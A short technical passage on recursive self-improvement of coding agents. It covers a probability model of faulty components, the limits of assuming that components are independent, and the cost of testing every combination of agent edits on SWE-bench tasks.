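If an agent has 50 components, ten of them faulty, and each task needs four, the chance that all four work is about 0.8^4, or 41%. When the agent fails a task, any of the four could be faulty. If another agent has solved the same task, comparing the two attempts can rule some of them out, so an edit is more likely to repair a real fault.

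The model assumes that whether one component is right doesn't depend on the others. Engineers try to create this independence with modules, but evolved code may not have it. For example, the exact-text editing command may be right for one agent but wrong for another whose other tools still call the old command.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) starts with edits that should be easier to combine. Its agents make several small changes separately, all to the same parent, so that each change's interfaces and dependencies are explicit and easy to compare. The project studies whether agents can then decide which changes to keep without testing every candidate on tasks. Testing would find conflicting edits more reliably, but it quickly becomes expensive. Six edits can be combined in 57 ways, counting every group of two or more. At the $350 that Zhang and colleagues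 estimated for 60 SWE-bench tasks, testing all 57 would cost about $20,000, nearly as much as their whole evolutionary run.
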